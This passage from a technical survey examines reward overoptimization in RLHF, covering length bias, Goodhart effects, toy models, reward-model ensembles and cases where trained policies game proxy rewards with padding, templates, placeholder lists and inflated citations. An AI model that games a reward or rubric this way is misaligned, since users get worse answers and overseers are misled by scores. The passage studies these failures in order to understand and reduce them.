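- Omission drops any answer more than 24 tokens longer than N from the update and puts a randomly chosen answer from the same batch in its place.
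- The higher KL penalty is the λ of 0.12 described above.

Win rates in the next table are against ordinary PPO, so 50% is a tie. "Failed" marks runs in which the reward did not rise during training.

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | 49% (128 tokens) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Long answers omitted | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
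| Higher KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Starting policy, untrained | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |

Four of the twelve runs failed. In the other eight, answers still grew longer than the starting policy's, and the reward stayed below that of ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues reasonably take the failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length, but omitting long answers also discards information. On Stack, the starting answers averaged 203 tokens and the cutoff was about 224, so training probably lost many samples, good and bad.

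The WebGPT run with reward scaling is more informative than the failures. Its proxy reward rose from −0.45 to −0.05, while ordinary PPO reached 0.25 with answers about 100 tokens longer. But annotators preferred each policy almost equally often, so about two fifths of ordinary PPO's gain in proxy reward had no detectable value to them. Overvalued length has this effect in a trained policy, with the proxy reward rising while the gold reward stays flat.

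The other datasets don't show the same pattern. On RLCD, the annotators clearly preferred ordinary PPO to every modified version, so the reward those versions gave up had reflected some improvement in the answers. On Stack, two of the changes failed and the other two left the answers almost as long as ordinary PPO's, so the remaining runs mostly show the effect of weaker optimization.

Changing the reward model worked better on Stack. A policy trained against the reward model from length-balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so the gain there evidently did not require longer answers. The same change failed on WebGPT and gave a win rate of only 44% on RLCD.

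### How far the 2023 results reach

All of these policies had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adjusts small matrices added to them. A larger policy, or one with all its weights free to change, might increase its reward in other ways. Answers grew longer with DPO as well as PPO. With DPO, the average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO did not lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on harmlessness alone, although the answers eventually began to look strange.

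At about the same time, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and also found a strong correlation between score and length. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), answers grew by 75 tokens under PPO and 110 under DPO. PPO still performed better, so the larger increase in length didn't produce the better answers, but the paper acknowledges that some of the improvement in creative writing may reflect GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

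The same doubt applies to AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which included an early GPT-4. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4 tends to prefer the longer of two comparable answers, but it also cites an analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests these explanations separately, using pairs where the longer answer adds mostly filler and pairs where the shorter answer is incomplete. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer in the first kind of pair and picked the complete answer 96% of the time in the second. All five judges could recognize completeness, so a preference for the longer answer is not always a mistake.

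If the 2023 annotators favoured longer answers, ordinary PPO's 58% on WebGPT overstates its improvement, since its answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's. That bias would also have helped ordinary PPO against reward scaling, which produced shorter answers, so the tie between them would reflect worse on ordinary PPO.

Singhal and colleagues' experiments never followed true reward past a peak. The standard runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement in either proxy reward or simulated preference. They also did not plot a gold reward against KL distance, so their figures are evidence about where the gain in reward came from, but not about why true reward later falls.

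### What newer models show

Researchers still cite the 2023 result as a general fact about RLHF. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) says the result shows that length explains most of the apparent gain, but notes that all the evidence comes from training on chat.

Answers still grow during RLHF. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO pushed them close to the longest the model could generate. This growth doesn't show how much of the reward gain comes from length. Singhal and colleagues measured the share of the proxy reward due to length, while later researchers have mostly corrected judged win rates for length or limited length during training. The percentages from these methods are not directly comparable.

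In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model not yet trained for conversation. They used 5,000 chat prompts, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and no KL penalty. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, rose from 26.5 to 79.4.

Arena-Hard also offers a score corrected for length and formatting. The correction lowered the trained policy's score from 79.4 to 77.0. Yin and colleagues give no corrected score for the base model, so the share of the total gain that remains after correction is unknown. They also trained a policy on maths problems using automatic checking instead of a reward model, and it scored 64.2 before correction and 62.8 after. The reward model's advantage over automatic checking therefore fell from 15.2 points to 14.2, which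 means length and formatting account for about one point of it.

The rise from 26.5 may also overstate the reward model's effect, since the maths-trained policy achieved most of it without any reward model. This is presumably because a base model improves a great deal just by learning to answer properly. But some of the gain from training with the reward model also appears on a test that doesn't use a judge. The policy trained on chat prompts solved 79.2% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 71.6% for the base model.

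With the same reward model, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, saw answers double in length. They started from versions of Qwen3 that could already chat, and trained them with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In a second set of runs they multiplied each reward by

1 / (1 + 0.33 · length / average length)

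where the average covers all the answers drawn for that prompt. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
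| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 |

With ordinary GRPO, the larger model gained 13 points and its answers doubled in length. With the length factor, it gained almost 16 points with practically no extra tokens. Longer answers were therefore not necessary for the gain, even though the policy wrote them whenever nothing discouraged it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B. A policy trained for quality alone wrote much longer answers than one trained with length control, but the two scored about the same after correction for length.

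How long a policy's answers are depends on its training prompts as well as the reward model. Yin and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and found that policies trained on more open-ended prompts wrote longer AlpacaEval answers.

Better reward models can also raise judged quality while answers get shorter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a reward model trained partly on people's written critiques with one trained only on which answer won. Averaged over four judges, the policy trained against the first won 52% of comparisons and the other policy won 39%. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, so its advantage can't have come from verbosity.

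Length also had some influence in *PIKA* (2025), where a reward model selected among existing answers, scoring five for each of 5,000 prompts. It gave the highest score to the longest answer on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. If the reward model had ranked answers mainly by length, it would have chosen the longest far more often.

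Training against rubrics (written checklists) can restore the link between reward and length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they satisfied more of the items that require something to be present. Items that require something to be absent had essentially no relationship with length. Some of this growth may be useful, since a longer answer can cover more points. The researchers note that each additional claim may be wrong, and that they haven't shown length to be the cause.

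For reasoning models, the length of the reasoning should be measured separately from the length of the final answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that total output grew quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so the extra reasoning could not have raised the reward directly. A decomposition that sorted these outputs by total length would attribute to length bias a gain that may have come from more thorough reasoning.

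In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. With the length factor, the score rose to 44.1 and answers grew only to 859 tokens. This is more direct evidence that length can do harm than anything in the 2023 experiments, because limiting length turned the loss into a gain. But the smaller model still improved on Arena-Hard under ordinary GRPO, and the larger model's AlpacaEval score rose from 50.2 to 53.5 even as its answers more than doubled in length. The figures cover only the start and end of training, so they don't show whether the smaller model's AlpacaEval score rose before it fell.

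## Why an overvalued feature can make true reward fall

True reward falls only if the changes that raise proxy reward harm answers more than any accompanying improvements help them. Harmless padding leaves true reward flat. Longer answers can evidently do harm, since Li and colleagues turned a loss on AlpacaEval into a gain by limiting length.

### Noise slows the rise but does not reverse it

The simplest fault a reward model can have is random noise. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy reward X̂ = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is noise that has nothing to do with X. If both are normally distributed, the answers with proxy score x̂ have an average gold reward of

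E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is between 0 and 1. It is ½ when the noise varies as much as the gold reward, so answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy score, on average, 2 points above average on gold reward. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so gold reward still rises with proxy reward, but more slowly. The researchers prove that nearly the same formula holds when the noise stays within a narrow range. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds in 2018 and called this kind regressional.

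Gold reward did fall in the 2022 experiments, so either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was responsible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed noise, where the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx). They prove that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

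It does so by making huge errors more common, though still rare. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises the average error by about 1.5, at a KL distance of only 0.013 nats. With normally distributed errors of the same spread, the same rise would require a KL distance of about 1.5 nats. The other 999 answers in every thousand are as good as before, so true reward hardly changes.

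Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the space, so more extreme sequences may exist.

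If the optimizer favours answers purely by their proxy score, independent error also can't push average true reward below the starting policy's, however heavy the error's tails. A better answer needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so the optimizer is at least as likely to keep it as a worse one. With heavy-tailed error, average true reward can rise and then fall back to its starting level. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO took Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score six points below where it started. If AlpacaEval measures true reward, independent error can't explain this loss, though training can also damage a policy in ways unrelated to the reward.

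Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Since reward models appear light-tailed and overoptimization still happens, they infer that the error must depend on true reward. They acknowledge, though, that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

Dependence can do damage even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In an example of theirs, quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model makes errors of variance 4 on answers within one point of average quality, and none on the rest. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre answers with lucky errors. Calculating the averages gives a true quality of 0.74 among answers that score at least 1 and only 0.34 among those that score at least 3. (The paper states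 that quality returns to 0 at the highest scores. It actually tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck. Improvement still stops there.)

### Length as a sign of quality and length taken too far

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two other kinds of Goodhart effect. In one, causal Goodhart, length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so padding an answer raises its score but not its quality. They expect this to look much like noise in their experiments, because some of the optimization goes into a feature that doesn't improve quality.

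In extremal Goodhart, the reward model learns a relationship that holds only within its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, and a policy can earn a high score by writing answers far longer than any in the data. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

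"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward, and so β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. It considers its 2022 models too weak for the fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. In its example of extremal Goodhart, selecting longer answers beyond some point "no longer improves quality". That alone would only flatten the curve. For true reward to fall, the additional length has to make answers worse.

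Their view can be tested, because if β comes from answers outside the training data, collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers should help. Assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds raises the final gold reward by βd·log k. In this calculation, fresh comparisons don't reduce the losses from noise that α reflects. Wolf and colleagues later found that repeated rounds prevented the collapse of gold reward, which fits this prediction but doesn't show which features of the answers caused the collapse.

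### A model with one overvalued feature

The following model is an illustration and comes from none of the papers. Let l be the length of an answer and q its quality in every other respect. Among the starting policy's answers, the two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let

proxy reward = q + c·l

true reward = q + a·l − b·l²/2

The reward model gives the same credit, c, for every additional unit of length. The true value of that unit at length l is a − b·l. If b is positive, this value shrinks as answers get longer and eventually becomes negative.

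Optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t × proxy reward) and rescales. This is the distribution that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ = 1/t, so a larger t means stronger optimization. For normal distributions the result is simple: the mean of q moves to t, the mean of l moves to ct, and the spreads stay the same. Average true reward was −b/2 at the start and is now t + act − b(1 + c²t²)/2, so it has changed by

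t(1 + ac) − bc²t²/2

The KL distance is t²(1 + c²)/2. Writing d for its square root and substituting for t gives

d(α − βd), with α = (1 + ac)·√(2/(1 + c²)) and β = bc²/(1 + c²)

Gao and colleagues fitted this form to their best-of-n results, so a single overvalued feature is enough to produce their curve. The match is not evidence that length produced the curve in their experiments, because the squared term in d comes directly from the squared penalty on length built into the model.

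With a = b = 0.5 and c = 1, d equals t and the changes from the starting policy are as follows:

| t | Mean length | Gain in proxy reward | True gain from quality | True gain from length | Total gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | −2 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | −12 | −4.00 |

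True reward peaks at t = 3, where the average answer is 3 standard deviations longer than at the start. With quality held fixed, true reward is highest at a length of a/b = 1, which the policy reaches at t = 1. Beyond that, extra length makes answers worse, but optimization also keeps improving quality, and until t = 3 the improvement is larger than the harm. Answers can therefore be much longer than readers want while true reward is still rising. Stopping at t = 1 would raise true reward by 1.25 instead of 2.25.

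Both of the Goodhart effects that involve length appear in the model. Setting a = b = 0 makes length worthless but harmless, which produces the causal Goodhart effect. True reward then rises linearly as d, whereas a proxy without length bias would give √2·d. Harmless padding therefore lowers α and leaves β at zero.

In an example of the extremal kind, a, b and c are all 0.5. The reward model gives length the weight that fits the starting policy's answers best on average, and its only error is missing the bend in the true relationship. True reward still peaks, but only at t = 10, a KL distance of 62.5 nats. Doubling c to 1 makes it peak earlier, at 9 nats. True reward can therefore fall even if the reward model doesn't overvalue length among ordinary answers, but overvaluing it there makes the fall come much sooner.

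### When harm from length produces a peak

If every extra word did the same amount of harm, true reward would have no peak in this model. With b = 0 and a negative, true reward changes by t(1 + ac), which is linear in t. It rises forever if the improvement in quality outweighs the harm, and falls from the start if the harm is greater. For true reward to rise and then fall, the harm has to grow relative to the improvement as optimization continues.

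True reward can fall because length becomes more harmful, or because quality stops improving. Suppose q can only be +1 or −1, each equally likely at the start, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Its average under optimization is tanh(t), which levels off as it approaches 1. A small constant harm of 0.1 per unit of length (a = −0.1, b = 0, c = 1) is then enough to make true reward peak near t = 1.8 and fall afterward, because the policy can barely improve quality any further while the score still favors longer answers.

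### What the share of the gain leaves open

In the model, quality adds t to the proxy reward and length adds c²t. Length's share of the gain is therefore c²/(1 + c²), or one half when c = 1. This share stays constant throughout training, so tracking it would not show when true reward had peaked.

The share of the reward gain that comes from length doesn't determine when true reward peaks. The share depends only on c, but the peak is at t = (1 + ac)/(bc²), which also depends on a and b, the parameters for length's true value. Halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from t = 3 to t = 6, and with b = 0 there is no peak. So Singhal and colleagues' finding that length accounted for 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT is compatible with an early fall in true reward, a late one or none.

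### One feature or a hundred

Now replace length by 100 independent features, such as the number of headings, the share of confident phrases or the use of particular stock words. Give each one a tenth of the former weights, c/10 in the proxy and a/10 in true reward, and keep b the same for each. Optimization raises each feature's mean to ct/10. The change in true reward is

t + 100 · (a/10)(ct/10) − 100 · b(ct/10)²/2 = t(1 + ac) − bc²t²/2

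which is exactly what it was with one feature. The KL distance is also the same, and so is the gain in proxy reward. No plot of these quantities against each other can tell the two cases apart.

The change in the answers is much easier to notice with one overvalued feature than with 100. With one feature, the average answer at the peak is longer than 99.9% of the starting policy's answers, and anyone who reads a few will notice. With 100 features, each has risen by only 0.3 standard deviations, which puts the average answer at about the 62nd percentile of the starting answers for that feature. Someone could detect a shift of this size by comparing 500 answers from before and after training, but only if they had thought to measure that feature.

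Tests on the starting policy's answers distinguish the two cases. The correlation between an overvalued feature and the proxy reward is 0.71 when there is one such feature and 0.07 for each feature when there are a hundred. These happen to be close to the correlations researchers have measured between length and proxy reward among answers to the same prompt, which are 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model of 2023 and 0.065 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. If true reward falls under optimization against a model with such a low correlation, length is less likely to account for the fall by itself, though the low value doesn't mean that the newer model has 99 other overvalued features.

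### A rare answer with a high score

So far the overvalued feature has grown steadily. It can also stay flat until true reward is already falling. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r = w·q + (1 − w)·s

(Gans writes α for the weight w.) Optimization again multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), so the share of answers with quality q changes in proportion to

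exp(wq/λ) · m(q)

where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − w)s/λ) over the starting policy's answers of quality q. If s is independent of q, then m(q) is the same for all answers and cancels, which leaves only the factor that favours good answers. This extends the argument about noise to any spurious feature, provided the averages are finite. A fall requires m(q) to be larger for worse answers, and by enough to outweigh exp(wq/λ).

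An example in the paper has three possible answers and w = 0.6:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the starting policy's answers, reward and quality correlate positively, because the bad answer is rare and the reward ranks the good answer above the fair one. Average quality is 0.743 at the start. As λ shrinks toward zero, the policy gives the bad answer every time and quality drops to 0.4. Gans reports only these two end points, but his numbers determine the whole path:

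| λ | Average quality | Average spurious score | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.743 | 0.265 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.250 | 4% |
| 0.035 | 0.862 | 0.255 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.385 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.752 | 69% |

Quality peaks near λ = 0.035. At that point the average spurious score is slightly lower than at the start, because the policy has mostly moved from the fair answer to the good one, which has a lower spurious score. The bad answer takes over only later. The spurious feature is the sole cause of the fall in this example, but its average at the peak doesn't indicate that quality is about to fall.

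*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Taking more samples only shifts the choice toward answers from the starting policy that have higher proxy reward. For accuracy to fall, the very highest-scoring answers must be correct less often than those scoring slightly lower, much as in the example above. The result therefore shows that the fault is at the top of the score range, but not which feature puts wrong answers there.

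### When the reward model leaves something out

True reward can also fall without any spurious feature. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of them good. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the optimizer can increase the included attributes only by taking resources from the omitted ones.

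Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and the other two at 7, so true utility is 16. Shifting resources until all four equal 5 raises true utility to 20. Continuing until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero lowers it to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

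Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two main conditions hold. The value of each attribute relative to the resources it uses must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. They also show that utility is sure to rise at first if the proxy contains the attributes worth most relative to the resources they use, the optimizer doesn't waste resources, and its steps are small.

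An answer also has limited room, and a reader has limited attention. If a reward model can detect detail, examples and clear structure but can't check facts, training may reduce accuracy in exchange for more of these features. A search for spurious features would find only good ones. This account could also cover length, because a reward model that doesn't account for the reader's time gives too much credit to whatever takes up that time. "Overvalues length" and "omits brevity" then describe the same fault. Gao and colleagues note the resemblance between extremal Goodhart and a proxy that fails to depend on relevant features. But if the omitted attribute is accuracy, answers could get worse while their length and formatting stay the same, and correcting the reward for length would not help.

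### Other shapes of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible courses for true reward under stronger optimization. The one-feature model can produce all of them, depending on the signs of two quantities:

| 1 + ac | b | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero or negative | Rises throughout |
| Positive | Positive | Rises, then falls |
| Negative | Negative | Falls, then rises |
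| Negative | Zero or positive | Falls throughout |

A negative b means that each additional unit of length adds more value than the last, as with a proof that is worth little until it is complete.

The shape also depends on how common the overvalued answers are at the start. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares two faulty scores for the same five answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
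|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overvalues the two rarest answers. Best-of-n with this proxy raises true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68, at n = 8 in the table, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows. Proxy B overvalues the worst answer, which is also the most common, so true reward falls from the start. A peak followed by a fall therefore suggests the overvalued answers were rare at first.

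They needn't be far from the starting policy in KL distance, though. In another of Wahi's examples, the policy starts with three equally likely answers, and the proxy overvalues one of them by one point. Moving 0.28 nats away from that answer reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, but moving only 0.013 nats toward it raises the error to 0.40. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. Wahi also notes that a proxy that overvalues all answers equally still ranks them correctly, so it causes no fall in true reward.

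The theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* says that best-of-n can produce no other shapes, whatever the true reward, as long as it is bounded. That is too broad. Rank the starting policy's answers by proxy reward, and suppose true reward is 1 for those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 1 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Expected true reward under best-of-n is then

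0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if average true reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases among the starting policy's answers. Length could satisfy this condition if answers improve with length up to some point and get worse beyond it. Several overvalued features that take effect at different scores might not.

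## Which output features grow while true reward falls

In theory, one overvalued feature is enough to make true reward rise and then fall. To test whether length or style does this in practice, researchers need to track both the gold reward and the answers through the same training run. In the experiments that come closest to this, the feature that grows varies. Answers get longer in some and shorter in one, while in others the most obvious change is a template or a stock phrase.

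### Long summaries, short summaries and lists

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes articles, and the reward comes from a classifier that judges whether the source supports the summary.

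The proxy reward models were versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger version, T5-XXL, supplied the gold reward. It was trained on the same data as the proxies, so the researchers also used a second judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data.

They trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalties and compared gold rewards at the resulting KL distances. At large distances, the T5-XXL reward often fell as the proxy reward rose, most clearly when training used a single reward model. The PaLM 2 judge showed more of this decline, which suggests that T5-XXL shared some of the proxies' errors.

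The researchers then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the starting policy's answers and the preference data. They picked out five features by hand:

| Task | Feature | Change during training | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Length | Doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Text in common with the post | Doubled | Slight preference for copying |
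| Helpfulness | Share of answers with a list | Rose to about 50% | About 8%, preferred or rejected |
| XSum/NLI | Length | Fell quickly | No comparisons used |
| XSum/NLI | Share of numerical tokens | Fell quickly | No comparisons used |

The two TL;DR features, summary length and copying from the post, may be a single feature. The researchers measured copying as the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary, with gaps allowed. A longer summary will usually have a longer sequence in common with the post, even if the proportion of the summary that is copied is no larger.

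On XSum/NLI, summaries got shorter instead. A short summary makes few claims that the source might not support, and leaving out a number avoids the risk of getting it wrong. The gold model for this task was a larger classifier of the same kind, so losing detail wouldn't lower the gold reward, although a reader might well mind.

Lists are the most surprising of these features because preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often, so checking the labels for a preference for lists would have given no warning. The reward models may have learned to reward something that lists often contain, such as separate concrete suggestions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

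The results also don't show that any of these features made gold reward fall. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted the features against training steps within a run, but gold reward against KL distance across runs with different penalties, so the two sets of curves can't be compared directly. The doubling in length comes from a policy trained against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. This ensemble had five separately pretrained members with 770 million parameters each. With ensembles of this type, the T5-XXL reward fell only when the members had 220 million parameters. So the summaries seem to have doubled in length without lowering that gold reward, either because the extra length did no net harm or because T5-XXL also overvalued it.

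### Why an ensemble shares the error

An ensemble of reward models should help when its members make different mistakes, and many of their mistakes did differ. On both TL;DR and Helpfulness, two separately pretrained reward models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Averaging their scores cancels much of this disagreement, and ensembles with separately pretrained members performed better at large KL distances.

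All the members of a reward model ensemble learn from the same comparisons. If the preferred summaries are slightly longer, each member can learn to favour length, and averaging their scores will preserve that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the choice between two answers is close, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy under optimization can therefore move to answers that all the members score wrongly in the same way.

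An invented example shows why more cautious ways of combining scores don't help much. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra unit of length. Their average adds 1.0. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, a rule the researchers also tried, leaves about 0.86 points per unit, and using only the lowest score leaves 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation would remove the incentive only if the standard deviation of the points added per unit were as large as their average.

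### Answers that turn into templates

Yang and colleagues measured gold reward at closer intervals. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions. The proxy reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which graded answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers, and Claude's score was the gold reward.

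Gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while proxy reward kept rising to 72%. In a second run, trained on science questions and tested on research questions from many fields, gold reward fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600.

The researchers also tracked the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the proxy judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 it was 41.5% in the medical run. The opposite error, where the proxy rejects a criterion that the gold judge accepts, affected only 2.5% of criteria, so almost all of the proxy's mistakes favoured the policy.

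However, overclaiming is a disagreement between judges, not a feature of the answers, so measuring it requires the gold judge. When the opposite error is rare, the overclaim fraction nearly equals the gap between the two scores. Over the last 200 steps of the medical run, the overclaim fraction averaged 40.4% and the gap averaged 40.3%. The rise in overclaiming therefore adds little information beyond the growing gap.

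The paper does not plot response length over training, but late in the science run every answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Rubrics encourage this when the same generic criterion, such as "well-organized", applies to many prompts, because a policy can then earn the same credit on all of them with one template.

Some evidence that templates did harm comes from the method that Yang and colleagues propose, rubric dropout. At each training step it leaves out a random share of the criteria, so that no template earns its credit every time. At step 600, the gold judge's pass rates on the science test differed most for criteria that require analysis:

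| Type of criterion | Ordinary training | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Make a comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| State a limitation | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Explain an impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Give an example | 59.5% | 63.4% |

Both policies satisfied the proxy judge about equally often, so under ordinary training more of the credit came from answers that lacked the required content. But the fall from the peak was still 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Either most of the fall had another cause, or templates still earned enough reward to be reinforced when half the criteria were missing.

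These runs don't separate length from templates. Answers with many headers are long, and answers that reach the length limit may stop before the analysis. Nearly all the settings were also run only once. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't make its score curve turn downward, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy's answers could.

### Legal answers that run out of room

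In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) wrote the proxy reward themselves, so they knew what it rewarded. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and scored each response on its number of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They measured each count in standard deviations from the starting policy's average and weighted the three 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

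| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when an answer was present | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

All three features grew as accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the fall does not clearly show that the policy got worse at law. The prompt required the answer on the last line, and generation stopped after 256 tokens. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training, so the limit probably cut off the answer in many cases.

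Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the policy learned to avoid giving definite answers. Testing the trained policy with a higher limit would help settle this, but they leave that test for later work. They also treat the higher accuracy among the remaining answers as weak evidence, because there were only about 35.

Length had the smallest weight in the score but the largest effect size. Its Cohen's d (the change in the average divided by the pooled standard deviation from before and after training) was 1.84, compared with 0.73 for legal terms and 0.56 for citations. Adding words may be easier for a policy than adding another citation. The weight a reward gives a feature is therefore a poor predictor of how much the feature will change.

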